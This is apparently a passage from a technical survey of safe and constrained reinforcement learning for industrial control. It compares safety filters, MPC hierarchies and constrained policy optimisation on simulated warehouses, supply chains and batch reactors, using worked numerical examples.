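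*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of filter, based on *control barrier functions*, which slows the system as it approaches the edge of a known safe set. For warehouse A, such a filter might let the stock fill at most half of the remaining space each day. With 180 units in stock, it would allow at most 190 tonight, so it would cap the load at 70.

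A simpler filter switches to a trusted backup controller whenever the proposal fails the check. The backup for A could send everything to B. If the stock starts at 180 units and the policy proposes 100 units every day, the loads to A are 0, 100, 100, 0 and 100. The stock is then 180 again and the pattern repeats. A still receives 60 units a day on average, about as many as with the filter that makes the smallest change, but the loads jump between 0 and 100. Oh and colleagues call this kind of oscillation "chattering". It may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a reactor whose coolant valve keeps opening and closing would probably be harder to run.

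### RL sets the target and MPC moves the plant

In a hierarchy, the policy chooses a target and MPC works out the moves, rather than the policy proposing every move as it does with a filter. For example, an RL policy could choose a target stock for A every Monday, based on handling prices and the season, and MPC could plan each day's load. If the policy sets a target of 230 units, MPC brings the stock as close to 230 as the 200-unit limit allows. Training for return lets the policy account for effects months ahead, while MPC needs a horizon only long enough to respect the limit.

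RL is not always needed to set targets. Bloor and colleagues explain that if a process settles much faster than prices change, each target is a separate optimisation problem that simpler methods can solve. RL is useful when the process and the prices change at similar speeds, because each target then affects which later targets are good. They also describe work by Zhang and Li in which RL adjusts the model inside an economic MPC, for example as a catalyst loses activity.

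Reiter and colleagues classify combinations of MPC and RL by where MPC appears in the learning system. It can be an expert that helps to train the policy, part of the deployed policy, or part of the critic. Safety filters and hierarchies both use MPC in the deployed policy. A network that has only learned to imitate an MPC expert runs without a solver, so nothing checks its actions against the limits.

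The position of the neural network also affects safety and the difficulty of the optimisation. In a hierarchy, the network runs first and passes its output to the solver, so a complicated network doesn't make the optimisation harder. When the network is part of the optimisation problem, as with a critic, the solver's calculations must include all its neurons. A third design runs the network alongside MPC and adds its output to the MPC action. Reiter and colleagues warn that this correction can make the action unsafe. Some hierarchies also let the network set the constraints, but a safety limit offers little protection if the network can loosen it.

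### What the checks require

| Method | How far it looks for a violation | What the engineer supplies | Computation before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Present action, or one step | The limit and, if it concerns states, a rule for predicting them | Almost none |
| Optimisation over a critic | Usually one step | The limits as equations and a model of how actions affect them | A mixed-integer programme |
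| Predictive safety filter | Several steps and a terminal set | The limits, a model and usually a bound on its error | A problem like that of MPC |
| RL above MPC | The MPC horizon | A complete MPC controller | An MPC problem |

All four methods require someone to specify the limit. Except for the simplest masks, they also need some model of how actions affect the limited quantity. These requirements remove part of RL's appeal. But a filter's model can be cruder than the one needed to optimise profit with MPC, provided its error bounds are correct. A cruder model has wider error bounds, which require larger margins and can reduce output.

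Checking or optimising each action also takes computing time. Reiter and colleagues note that a neural network's response time usually has a firm upper limit, whereas a nonlinear MPC solver often has no such limit and may not return a feasible solution. A filter therefore needs a fallback, such as the remaining actions in its last feasible plan.

Recent work tries to learn the model from data. Goodall fits a Gaussian process to measurements from the running system. This statistical model gives an error range with each prediction. Before each action, the program predicts what would happen if the learned policy acted once and a backup controller then took over. If the backup would very probably return the system to a control invariant set within a fixed number of steps without violating a limit, the program applies the policy's action. Otherwise, the backup acts. The risks add up over a run,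 so a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step.

An earlier filter of this type, model predictive shielding, assumed known, deterministic dynamics. Goodall drops this assumption and reports no violations on a set of continuous-control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. However, the proof still requires a backup controller, a set of states in which that controller can keep the system, and a known bound on disturbances, and it holds only once the model's error ranges are accurate. Whoever supplies the set of states must already know a good deal about the dynamics near a stable operating point. The method mainly learns how far outside that set the policy can safely go.

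### Learning from corrected actions

A filter can prevent overflow and still lead the policy to learn a poor allocation. Suppose the day's 100 units consist of 50 heavy and 50 light ones. Sending a heavy unit to A instead of B saves $3, and sending a light one saves $1. A policy trained without the limit would send all 100 to A, which has room for 80. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes, removes 10 of each, so A receives 40 heavy and 40 light units and the company saves $160. Sending 50 heavy and 30 light units would save $180.

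Gros and colleagues show that a filter risks this loss whenever it corrects an action chosen by Q-learning, because the nearest permitted action is not necessarily the best one. They recommend optimising the critic's estimate over the permitted actions instead, which finds the $180 load if the critic is accurate.

The problem also affects methods that adjust a policy by following the gradient of its return. Suppose the policy proposes 45 units of each product and the filter again reduces this to 40 of each. An algorithm that ignores the filter calculates that another heavy unit adds $3 and another light one adds $1, so it raises both proposals until they reach 50. The warehouse still receives 40 of each. Adding one light unit to the proposal actually loses $1, because the warehouse then receives half a light unit more and half a heavy unit less.

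Gros and colleagues correct the gradient by multiplying it by a matrix that describes how the filter's output responds to the proposal. In this example, the matrix changes the gradient from (3, 1) to (1, −1). The algorithm now raises the heavy proposal and lowers the light one until they reach 50 and 30, respectively. The correction is simpler for policies that choose actions at random. The algorithm uses the probability of the action the policy proposed and the advantage of the action the plant received.

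Even a correct gradient can leave the policy stuck. With one product and 180 units in A, the filter changes every proposal from 80 to 100 into 80. If the best load is 60, perhaps because an urgent delivery will need the space tomorrow, a policy that proposes 100 gets no sign of it, because lowering the proposal to 95 changes neither the load nor the reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

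An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of each proposal, or as part of the policy, so that the gradient passes through the filter. Both approaches have the same best achievable return, and for a class of algorithms with stochastic policies, even the training updates are identical. In a comparison on four simulated tasks with deterministic policies, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better in three, including one that balanced indoor temperature against electricity cost. Several training runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. A perfect critic would assign the same value to every proposal between 80 and 100, but the small errors in a learned critic can create enough gradient to move the policy out of that range.

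A common remedy is to penalise the correction in the reward, which gives the policy a reason to lower its proposals. If the filter lowers proposals to 80 and the penalty is 0.1 times the square of the correction, a proposal of 100 is penalised by $40 and a proposal of 81 by 10 cents. The engineer again has to choose a weight, and Markgraf and colleagues found that large weights could seriously reduce performance on a pendulum task. But a bad weight affects only the return, since the filter still enforces the limit. The penalty also improved training when the filter was treated as part of the policy. The better of two versions then matched or exceeded the alternative in every task with deterministic policies, though it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

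Oh and colleagues argue that filtering need not reduce the return that a policy eventually reaches. Their theorem covers a filter that keeps the system inside the largest control invariant set and changes only actions that would take it outside. Such a filter leaves every safe action available, including the load of 50 heavy and 30 light units. If an algorithm finds the best policy in the filtered environment, that policy performs as well as the best safe policy. In their experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, filtered training caused no violations and ended with returns at least as high as those of unfiltered training.

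The theorem is consistent with the findings on aliasing, because it assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy, which aliasing can prevent. The theorem also assumes a perfect filter, which few real plants could have. A filter based on a smaller set permanently rules out some safe actions, and more training can't recover the profit they would have brought.

The filter also has to stay in place after training. Proposals of 80 and 100 earned the same reward when A held 180 units, so unless training penalised corrections, the policy may well have settled on 100. If someone then removed the filter, A would be 20 units over its capacity on the first night and another 40 over on each night after that.

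## Simulated supply chains and shared warehouses

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups tried these methods on simulated supply chains and warehouses. Their results depend heavily on how the simulator handles an order or delivery that exceeds a limit. It may refuse the excess, discard it, or accept it and apply a penalty. A policy that does well under one of these rules can do badly under another.

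### Taking the penalty at once

*OR-Gym* (Hubbs, Perez and colleagues, 2020) is a free library of planning problems for RL. One of them is set in a data centre, but its limit works like a warehouse's capacity. Every 20 minutes for a simulated day, a request arrives for a virtual machine, which needs a certain share of a computer's processor and memory. The controller must place it on one of 50 computers. It loses points for unused capacity on every computer that is running. If it overloads a computer, it loses 1,000 points and the day ends.

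They trained PPO twice with otherwise identical settings, once with an action mask that removed every computer too full for the request and once without it. They compared both versions with a simple rule that uses the first computer with room, and with a rolling optimisation that, much like MPC, replans the rest of the day at every step.

| Method | Mean score over 100 days | Standard deviation |
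|---|---|---|
| PPO without a mask | −1,040 | 17 |
| First computer with room | −556 | 111 |
| PPO with a mask | −511 | 110 |
| Rolling optimisation | −439 | 111 |

Without the mask, the policy learned to overload a computer as soon as it could. It never learned that a whole day of sensible placements loses only about half as many points as the overload penalty. Suppose each of the day's 72 placements loses 7 points, which is close to the average for the masked policy. A complete day then scores −504, while a day that ends in an overload scores −1,070 after 10 requests and −1,420 after 60. If exploration always causes an overload sooner or later, the shortest days score best, so the policy learns to overload a computer sooner.

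Hubbs and colleagues advise making the penalty large enough to prevent this behaviour. In the example, however, a penalty of 10,000 would lower the scores of both failed days equally, so the shorter one would still score higher. The learner has to complete some days before it can learn that completing them is better. Hubbs and colleagues gave the unmasked version no tuning of its own, and they acknowledge that more tuning or a different design might have helped, so the experiment shows how a penalty can fail but doesn't show that it always will.

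The mask needs no forecast here because a request takes up space immediately, whereas a warehouse's goods may arrive days after the order.

### Limits on orders in a chain of suppliers

The same library simulates a supply chain with four stages, from a retailer back to a producer with unlimited raw material. Customers want 20 units a day on average, and orders take 3, 5 or 10 days to arrive, depending on the stage. A supplier can't ship more than it can produce in a day or more than it has in stock. If the retailer requests 150 units from a supplier that can produce 100 a day and has 60 in stock, the simulator ships 60 and records the other 90 as unfilled, at a cost of 7.5 cents each.

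This cap is an action constraint, even though it changes with the supplier's stock, and it does not prevent overflow at the receiving warehouse. Hubbs and colleagues state that each storage area has limited capacity, but their equations contain no term for goods that don't fit. Surplus stock only incurs a holding cost of 5 to 15 cents per unit per day. A high score in this chain is therefore little evidence that a policy can keep a warehouse from overflowing.

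Sabal Bermúdez and colleagues turned the chain into a constrained problem by switching off the library's cap and counting how often an order broke one of the two limits. Of the three stages that place orders, the first two face both limits and the last faces only the production limit, so a 30-day run can have up to 150 violations. The budget was 15. An order one unit too large counts the same as one a hundred units too large, so the count gives a policy that will break a limit anyway no incentive to keep the excess small.

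They compared their own method, distributional constrained policy optimisation (DCPO), with three others: trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which is unconstrained; CPO, which extends TRPO; and a version of TRPO with the Sauté budget variable in its state.

#### How DCPO reshapes the cost

DCPO's network outputs a probability distribution over possible violation totals, from which the program calculates how confident it is that the policy is over or under budget. Before each update, it multiplies both the measured violations J_C and the budget d by 1 + ρ, where

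ρ = β · P(J_C > d) if the policy exceeded the budget

ρ = −β · P(J_C < d), but never below −ε, if it stayed within the budget

Multiplying both numbers by the same positive factor can't turn a violation into a success, but it changes the gap between them. In one set of experiments, β was 100 and ε was 0.15. Suppose the policy averages 15.5 violations and the network estimates a 60% probability that the policy is over budget. The factor is then 61, which raises the excess from 0.5 to 30.5. CPO might have found a step that removed an excess of 0.5 and also raised the return. Probably no step within the trust region can remove 30.5, so the algorithm takes its recovery step, which only reduces violations.

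The effect is much milder below the budget. If the policy averages 14 violations, ρ reaches its floor of −0.15 once the network's confidence that the policy is within budget reaches 0.15%. The factor is then 0.85, which shrinks the room for further violations from 1 to 0.85. DCPO can therefore still approach the budget, but it retreats sharply after crossing it.

#### What the four algorithms did

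Each algorithm trained from ten random starts. The table gives test results after training, with returns divided by DCPO's average return and violations divided by the budget. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Algorithm | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.12 (0.11) | 2.49 (0.20) |
| CPO | 1.50 (0.30) | 1.23 (0.07) |
| DCPO | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.95 (0.03) |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.79 (0.23) | 0.76 (0.16) |

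TRPO averaged about 37 violations, CPO 18, DCPO 14 and Sauté TRPO 11. CPO exceeded the budget in every test run, while DCPO did so in only a few. A version of DCPO without reshaping learned faster than CPO at first but ended with similar returns and violations. The reshaping, rather than the distribution alone, therefore seems to have brought DCPO within the budget.

The ranking by return is the same as the ranking by violations, and TRPO's high return should be treated with some caution. Read literally, the study's equations let an order above the cap go through in full, which can push the supplier's stock below zero. Part of TRPO's return may therefore come from selling goods the supplier didn't have, whereas a real supplier would have shipped only what it had. The comparison between DCPO and Sauté TRPO is more useful because both stayed within the budget on average. DCPO earned 27% more,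 partly by using more of its budget.

Restoring the library's original cap would have eliminated the violations without constrained learning, so a company with this limit would not need a CMDP. The experiment is still a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can meet a budget, and it gives an example where CPO cannot.

### Fewer penalties without a constraint

Burtea and Tsay tested two versions of their optimisation over a critic on a three-level chain from the same library. OMLT-DDPG uses the solver only in training. For each sampled state, the solver finds the permitted order with the highest estimated return, and a policy network learns to copy it. The network then runs the chain without the solver. SAFE still uses the solver during operation, so every order comes from an optimisation that includes the limits.

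They trained from five random starts, then ran the simulated supply chain on new random demand without further learning. For comparison, they included TRPO, CPO and RCPO (the learned-multiplier method from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*).

| Method | Reward in deployment | Penalties in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| OMLT-DDPG | 433.9 ± 23.9 | 40.3 ± 21.8 |
| SAFE | 365.0 ± 35.4 | 0 ± 0 |
| CPO | 359 ± 10.1 | 48.0 ± 8.8 |
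| TRPO | 340.7 ± 9.3 | 19.2 ± 5.8 |
| RCPO | 280.8 ± 19.3 | 36.3 ± 2.5 |

SAFE incurred no penalties because the solver can't return an order outside the limits it has received. Its reward was 16% lower than OMLT-DDPG's but slightly higher than CPO's. OMLT-DDPG learned only from permitted orders but still incurred penalties, because a small error in copying an order near a limit can push it past that limit.

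Burtea and Tsay describe their limits as inventory capacities. But if goods arrive days after the order, a solver that checks only the present step cannot rule out an overflow when they arrive. SAFE's perfect record is easier to explain if the limits apply to orders, as they do in the library's equations. The record is good evidence that a solver enforces a limit it can calculate when it decides, but much weaker evidence that it keeps inventory within capacity.

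Surprisingly, TRPO, which has no constraint, incurred less than half as many penalties as CPO in deployment. It also incurred fewer over the last 20 training episodes (2,023 against 2,727). The deployment gap is several times the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five starts.

Part of the explanation may be that violations already lowered the reward. The simulator subtracts a holding cost for surplus stock and a penalty for stock above capacity, so an algorithm that is good at maximising reward has some incentive to avoid both. CPO allows violations up to a budget, and Burtea and Tsay don't say what budget they gave it. It may also have exceeded that budget through approximation errors, as it did for Sabal Bermúdez and colleagues. The published numbers are not enough to separate these explanations. Whether an unconstrained policy breaks a limit depends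 a great deal on whether doing so raises the reward. In the earlier comparison, where violations did not lower the reward and probably raised it, CPO had half as many as TRPO.

RCPO's results show that training penalties can be a poor guide to safety in deployment. RCPO had by far the lowest penalties of these three algorithms at the end of training, at 47, but almost twice TRPO's penalties in deployment. The study's text describes OMLT-DDPG's penalties as smaller than those of the other algorithms, but its table lists lower penalties for both TRPO and RCPO.

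OMLT-DDPG was trained on 4,500 simulated days, compared with 45,000 for RCPO and 6 million for CPO and TRPO. Training took about three hours of computing time, compared with one hour for CPO, because OMLT-DDPG solved an optimisation problem for every training sample. Even 4,500 days is more than 12 years of daily orders, so a company would still have to train the policy in a simulator.

### Products that compete for the same shelves

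Other simulators include a storage area that can fill up. In the one used by Harsha and colleagues, warehouses can dispose of stock above capacity for a fee. They tested their method on networks with up to 20 retailers and several warehouses, and compared it with four other RL algorithms and with base-stock rules, which order enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit back to a fixed level. They report average profit gains of as much as 14.7% and attribute them to better control of inventory costs, especially where space was limited. Since this simulator puts a price on overflow, the most profitable policy may sometimes buy goods and then pay to dispose of them.

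#### Discarding a share of every delivery

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shared Resources for Inventory Management* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2022) simulates a shop in which all products share one storage space and a separate learner orders each product. If the day's deliveries don't fit, the simulator discards the same proportion of each delivery. The shop has already paid for the whole order, so the only cost of discarding a unit is its purchase price.

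This rule can reward ordering too much of a product. Suppose two products share an empty store with room for 100 units. Both cost $3 a unit and sell for $10, and customers will buy everything the store can stock.

| Orders for X and Y | Units that fit | Profit on X | Profit on Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | $350 | $350 | $700 |
| 60 and 60 | 50 and 50 | $320 | $320 | $640 |
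| 90 and 60 | 60 and 40 | $330 | $220 | $550 |

If the order for each product is 60 units, raising X's order to 90 increases the profit on X by $10, because X gets 10 of Y's spaces, but it also costs the shop $90. A learner will make that change if its reward is the profit on X alone, but not if its reward is the shop's total profit.

The formula printed in the study also discards too little when the store already contains stock. It divides the excess by all the goods that would be in the store, but applies that share only to the deliveries. With a capacity of 100, 60 units left after the day's sales and 60 arriving, the excess is 20, so the simulator would discard 20/120, or one sixth, of the delivery. That removes 10 units and leaves 110. Dividing the excess by the 60 arriving units would correct this. The code may not have this error, but anyone who builds a simulator from the published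 equations would reproduce it.

Ding and colleagues proposed a training method called CD-PPO for shops with many products. It runs all the policies together and records, for each product, how much space the others use each day. It then trains each product's policy separately against that recording before making a new recording. This is much faster than simulating the whole shop at every step. The method assumes that no single product has much effect on the total space in use, and that the policies change slowly enough for the recording to remain useful.

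They tested it on real sales histories, with four random starts for each algorithm, and compared it with IPPO, which gives each product its own PPO learner. The table shows average profits for the versions in which each learner's observations included how full the store was.

| Products | Total space | IPPO, reward is the shop's profit | IPPO, reward is the product's profit | CD-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
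| 5 | 50 | 63 | 43 | 41 |
| 5 | 100 | 93 | 91 | 99 |
| 50 | 500 | 367 | 250 | 311 |
| 50 | 2,000 | −1,103 | 546 | 695 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −670 | −1,126 | 660 |
| 100 | 4,000 | −6,019 | 148 | 1,298 |

With five products and 50 spaces, the shared reward clearly outperformed CD-PPO. It also did better with 50 products and 500 spaces, though that difference is within the variation between runs. Ding and colleagues suggest that under very tight limits, learners with a shared reward learn to make room for one another, while separate training makes this difficult. This fits the example with X and Y. With 100 products, the shared reward failed badly, perhaps because each learner's orders affect the total too little for it to learn which ones helped.

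CD-PPO's weakness therefore appears where capacity matters most and the assumption about small products is least accurate, such as in a shop with five products, where one large order can fill the storage space.

The results don't clearly show how CD-PPO compares with ordinary ordering rules. For 50 products and 500 spaces, the main results give a base-stock rule a profit of 688, but the appendix gives −398 for the same setting. In both cases, the researchers chose the rule's parameters with knowledge of future demand. With the same advance knowledge, a rule that waits until stock falls to a set level and then orders up to a higher one beat CD-PPO in all six settings in the main results. All these results measure profit, so they don't show how many goods the shop threw away.

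#### Making room for critical parts first

*MARLIM* (Leluc, Kadoche and colleagues, 2023) studies warehouses that supply a production line, where running out of a part can stop production. When deliveries don't fit, the simulator scales them down to fill the free space exactly and gives more of that space to parts with a high shortage cost. It still charges the full order cost and adds no separate charge for overflow.

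Over-ordering a critical part is therefore less risky than over-ordering an ordinary one, because the simulator rejects a smaller share of the critical part. The policy may come to rely on this priority. If staff at the real warehouse unload lorries in order of arrival, a load of ordinary parts could fill the space that critical parts would have received in the simulator.

The printed formula has a fault here as well. Suppose 50 spaces are free, and 10 critical parts and 90 ordinary ones arrive. A shortage costs $9 per critical part and $1 per ordinary part. The formula multiplies the delivery of critical parts by

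50 × 9 / (9 × 10 + 1 × 90) = 2.5

so the warehouse gains 25 critical parts from a delivery of 10. It also accepts 25 ordinary parts, which fills the 50 spaces exactly. The stock total looks correct, and only a comparison of units delivered with units received would expose the error. If the multiplier could not exceed 1, the warehouse would accept all 10 critical parts and 40 ordinary ones.

Leluc and colleagues fitted the demand and delivery times in their simulator to up to 20 years of company records and ran it for 240 months at a time. They tested groups of 5, 10 and 20 parts that shared storage. In the group of 20, RL had an average cost of $14.2 million and 2 shortages, compared with $63.3 million and 23 shortages for a standard reorder rule and $38.0 million and 11 shortages for a third controller, which they call an oracle.

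These savings of more than 75% over the reorder rule reflect the weakness of the rule as much as the quality of the RL policy. Whenever stock falls below a safety level, the rule orders the part's maximum capacity. If it looks only at stock on hand, as the description suggests, it will repeat the order every month until the first one arrives. The warehouse could then receive and pay for three full loads of a part with a three-month delivery time, with room for only one. The "oracle" knows the average demand but orders a random amount around that average each month without checking the stock. A fairer baseline would count goods in transit and have parameters suited to the shared space. The main results cover costs and shortages, but not how often the learned policy overfilled the warehouse.

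### Charging each product for space

*Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, a paper by Amazon researchers, uses a price to coordinate products, rather than discarding a share of every delivery as the shop does. In each period, each product is charged a fee for every unit of space it occupies. Suppose the fee is $2 a week, and an extra unit of product X earns $5 in that time while an extra unit of Y earns $1. The policy keeps stocking X and stops stocking Y. A higher fee frees more space.

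The fee works like a Lagrange multiplier, but it changes from week to week. The policy receives a forecast of future fees as an input, since an order placed today will need space weeks later. The simulator doesn't enforce the capacity limit, so goods that exceed it still enter the warehouse and remain available for sale.

The researchers trained a second network, the neural coordinator, to set the fees. Once the demand is known, a program can search for the fees that would have kept the policy within the limit. The coordinator learns to forecast those fees from the information available beforehand. Its forecasts change what the policy orders and therefore how full the warehouse becomes. The training procedure collects the new situations that result, finds the right fees for them and trains the coordinator again.

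The usual alternative is MPC, which would forecast the coming weeks and search for suitable fees. But Amazon's RL policy bases its orders on many quantities, including customer visits, costs and prices, and MPC would have to forecast all of them together to predict those orders. The coordinator avoids this by forecasting the fees directly.

#### The test with 250,000 products

The researchers trained both networks on 250,000 products sold in the United States between June 2017 and February 2020, and tested them on sales from May 2022 to May 2023. Because Amazon's history contains only one sequence of storage limits, they generated 100 artificial ones, with sudden jumps like those caused by a building opening or closing.

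In tests that began with stock on hand and goods in transit, the RL policy without storage fees exceeded the limit by 31.4% on average, and by more than 10% in 42.2% of weeks. With the neural coordinator, the average excess fell to 2.4% overall and was 4.6% in the weeks when space was tight. The researchers note that many of the artificial limits were much stricter than a real company would tolerate before building more space.

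The coordinated RL policy also had a higher reward and smaller violations than a base-stock policy with fees set by MPC. The two differ in both the ordering policy and the method of setting fees, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the neural coordinator. Unlike MPC that includes a capacity limit in every plan, the MPC in this test set fees for the base-stock policy, which could still exceed the limit.

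An average excess of 2.4% is a large improvement, but a real warehouse would still need space for the excess goods. The researchers chose to test storage limits because they are harder to satisfy than limits on incoming deliveries. Ordering nothing is enough to stay within a delivery limit, but stock falls only when customers buy it.

#### Why many products make the problem easier

The constraint in Amazon's problem applies to expected stock in each period, so how well it prevents overflows depends on the number of products. If the stock of each product varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the total for 250,000 equally large products has a standard deviation of only 0.2% of its mean. Keeping the expected total slightly below capacity would then prevent nearly every overflow. With five products, the standard deviation is 45% of the mean, and the same constraint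 would allow frequent overflows.

The study also proves that testing is more reliable with more products. The error in the measured total violation grows at most with the square root of the number of products, while total stock grows in proportion to that number, so quadrupling the number of products halves the bound on the relative error. However, the bound also grows with the square of the test's length. The proof assumes that changing one product's history has only a limited effect on total orders, and that demand for different products is independent. A holiday rush violates the second assumption because it raises demand for thousands of products at once, and warehouses are likely to be fullest just before the rush.

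### The cost of one unit too many

The simulators differ most in what happens to the first unit beyond the limit.

| Study | What the simulator does with the excess | What the excess costs the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbs and colleagues, supply chain | Leaves that part of the order unfilled | A few cents per unit |
| Sabal Bermúdez and colleagues | Accepts the order and counts a violation | Part of the violation budget, whatever the size of the excess |
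| Harsha and colleagues | Disposes of it | A disposal charge |
| Ding and colleagues | Discards an equal share of each delivery | The purchase price |
| Leluc and colleagues | Turns it away, with priority for critical parts | The ordering cost |
| *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* | Stores it | The current fee for space |

The first two rows concern orders that a supplier cannot fill, and the other four concern goods that a warehouse cannot hold.

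A small change in these costs can alter what the policy learns. Suppose a unit costs $3 and sells for $10, and the simulator discards it at no further charge if it doesn't fit. Ordering one more unit is profitable on average if the chance that it will fit and sell is above 30%. If the real warehouse has to pay another $5 to send back a unit that doesn't fit, and units go unsold only for lack of space, that chance must be above 53%. A policy trained in the simulator would still order a unit with a 40% chance of selling, and each such order would lose $2 on average at the real warehouse.

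## Simulated reactors and batch processes

In a batch process, operators fill a vessel, run it for a few hours or days, and empty it before starting again. Makers of medicines and speciality chemicals often use batch processes. According to Bloor and colleagues, the main aim is a good result at the end of the batch, such as a high yield, and the main difficulties are large uncertainties and strongly nonlinear dynamics.

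A batch may not recover from a constraint violation the way an overfull warehouse can when customers draw down the stock. If the temperature exceeds its maximum, the product may be worthless whatever the controller does afterwards, and a reaction that releases heat can run away and endanger people. Temperature limits apply throughout the batch, while others, such as a minimum purity, apply only at the end. A volume limit also applies throughout, but if nothing leaves the vessel until the batch is over, it limits the total feed the controller can add during the run.

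Reactors are also nonlinear, so the effect of an action depends on the reactor's current state. One more lorry adds 100 pallets to a warehouse whether it is empty or nearly full. But if a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 K, it releases heat eight times as fast at 420 K as at 390 K, and a feed rate that is harmless in a cool reactor can overwhelm the cooling in a hot one.

Because a single violation can ruin a batch, researchers usually measure the share of batches that stay within every limit at every step. A requirement on that share is called a *joint chance constraint*, and it is much stricter than requiring the same percentage for each limit at each step separately. With two limits and 12 steps, a batch has to pass 24 checks. If it passes each one with 99% probability and the checks are independent, 79% of batches pass them all.

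### Predicting the worst moment still to come

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, trained a critic to estimate the return, and a second network for each limit to predict the worst violation between now and the end of the batch. If gₜ is the amount by which the state exceeds the limit at step t, negative when it is within, the second network learns to predict

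ĝₜ = max(gₜ, gₜ₊₁, … , g_T)

where T is the last step. Suppose the limit is 420 K and the temperatures in a simulated batch are 395, 405, 424 and 410 K. The excesses are −25, −15, 4 and −10, so the values to learn are 4, 4, 4 and −10. The first action gets a value of 4 although the reactor was still cool at the time. This gives the controller the foresight that a check on the next step alone would lack.

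Before each action, the controller searches for the action with the highest estimated return among those for which

G(s, a) + b ≤ 0

where G is the network's prediction and b is a margin, which the process control literature calls a *backoff*. The margin is necessary because a network trained in this way predicts something close to the average of the worst violations that can follow. If it predicts exactly zero, many batches will still exceed the limit.

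The method was tested on two simulated processes. In the first, cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural colourant, over ten days. Every 20 hours the controller sets the light intensity and nitrate inflow. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg per litre, and the ratio of product to biomass must not exceed 11 mg per gram.

The second is a reactor in which substance A turns into B, releasing heat, and B turns into the product C, absorbing heat. The batch lasts four hours, and every 24 minutes the controller sets the feed of A and the temperature of the cooling jacket. The reactor must stay below 420 K and its contents below 800 litres.

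| Process | Margin | Batches that violated a limit | Product at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioreactor | none | 82% | 0.169 |
| Bioreactor | tuned for 1% violations | 1% | 0.166 |
| Heated reactor | none | 44% | 680 |
| Heated reactor | tuned for 10% violations | 9% | 532 |

The bioreactor's percentages come from 400 test runs. The margins reduced its product by less than 2%, but they reduced the heated reactor's product by 22%, even though the heated reactor's target was looser. The remaining 9% of batches there all exceeded the temperature limit. A plant that ran one such batch a day would overheat the vessel about 33 times a year.

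These percentages don't measure how far the state went beyond the limit. In the bioreactor, the violations without margins may well have been small. Pan and colleagues made three model parameters random, each with a variance equal to 10% of its mean, which gives a standard deviation of only 1.5 to 2.4% of the mean. The best plan without margins runs along the limit, so even small variations push many batches over it.

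The study also applies its limits only at the decision times. In the heated reactor, the temperature could rise above 420 K and fall again within 24 minutes without counting as a violation. A real plant would need more frequent checks.

Training used 2,000 rounds of 100 simulated batches. At ten days a batch, these would take nearly 5,500 years to run in the bioreactor, so the method depends on a simulator even though the learning uses no equations.

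### How large a margin has to be

Suppose the peak temperature of a batch is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 4 K. If the policy keeps the average peak at exactly the 420 K limit, half of the batches exceed it. Suppose the engineer then lowers the limit by b kelvin during training, and the policy's average peak falls by the same amount.

| Margin b | Average peak | Batches within the true limit of 420 K | Expected violations in 1,000 runs |
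|---|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 420 K | 50% | 500 |
| 4 K | 416 K | 84.1% | 159 |
| 8 K | 412 K | 97.7% | 23 |
| 10 K | 410 K | 99.4% | 6 |
| 12 K | 408 K | 99.9% | 1 |

A target of 99% requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or 9.3 K. The first few kelvin bring most of the benefit. Going from 97.7% to 99.9% takes another 4 K and, in many reactors, lowers output. The example assumes that the standard deviation stays at 4 K, but a new policy can change it, so in practice the program has to retrain the policy for each margin and count the violations.

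Such a count is only an estimate. If a policy keeps 98.5% of batches within the limit, a test of 1,000 runs will have 15 violations on average, but about 12% of such tests will have ten or fewer, and the policy will appear to meet the 99% target.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, therefore apply their target to a lower bound on the true probability rather than to the measured share. They calculate this bound with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard statistical method that finds the lowest true probability reasonably compatible with the count. To be 99% confident that at least 99% of batches stay within the limit, 1,000 runs may contain at most two violations. The 10 K margin is large enough, but it would produce about six violations and usually fail this test, while the 12 K margin would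 usually pass. With 10,000 runs, the test allows 77 violations and the 10 K margin would produce about 62, so more computing time can reduce the required margin by 2 K.

The study's printed formula for the lower bound uses ε, the accepted chance of error, where it should use 1 − ε. For 30 violations in 1,000 runs, the printed formula would give a lower bound of 98%, which is higher than the measured 97%. The corrected formula gives about 95.5%. The published results fit the corrected formula, so the error is probably only in the text.

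Even the correct bound applies only to a single policy tested on fresh runs. A program that tries many margins and keeps the one that passes is more likely to accept an inadequate policy by chance. The search by Petsagkourakis and colleagues took up to 13 rounds. If each of 13 inadequate policies has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can approach 13%. Testing the final policy on new runs would remove this problem with little extra computation.

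Running more simulations does not correct an inaccurate simulator. If real batches peak 4 K higher than simulated ones, a 10 K margin shrinks to 6 K, and 93% of batches stay within the limit instead of 99.4%.

### Training for a stated probability

Petsagkourakis and colleagues used the same cyanobacteria process and the same two limits as Pan and colleagues. Their method trains the policy network directly, so the controller doesn't have to search for an action at each step. The network also receives the two previous states and actions. Before reinforcement learning starts, it can learn to imitate an existing controller, which avoids a long period of random exploration.

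The method first trains a policy without margins and simulates it many times. For each limit and each step, it sets an initial margin equal to the distance between the average and a high percentile of the simulated values, so steps where batches vary more get larger margins. The reward then includes a penalty for exceeding the tightened limits. An outer search multiplies all the margins for a limit by a common factor, retrains the policy starting from the previous one, and simulates it again, repeating until the lower bound is close to the target. The penalty weight is still arbitrary, but a poor choice shows up in the simulated runs.

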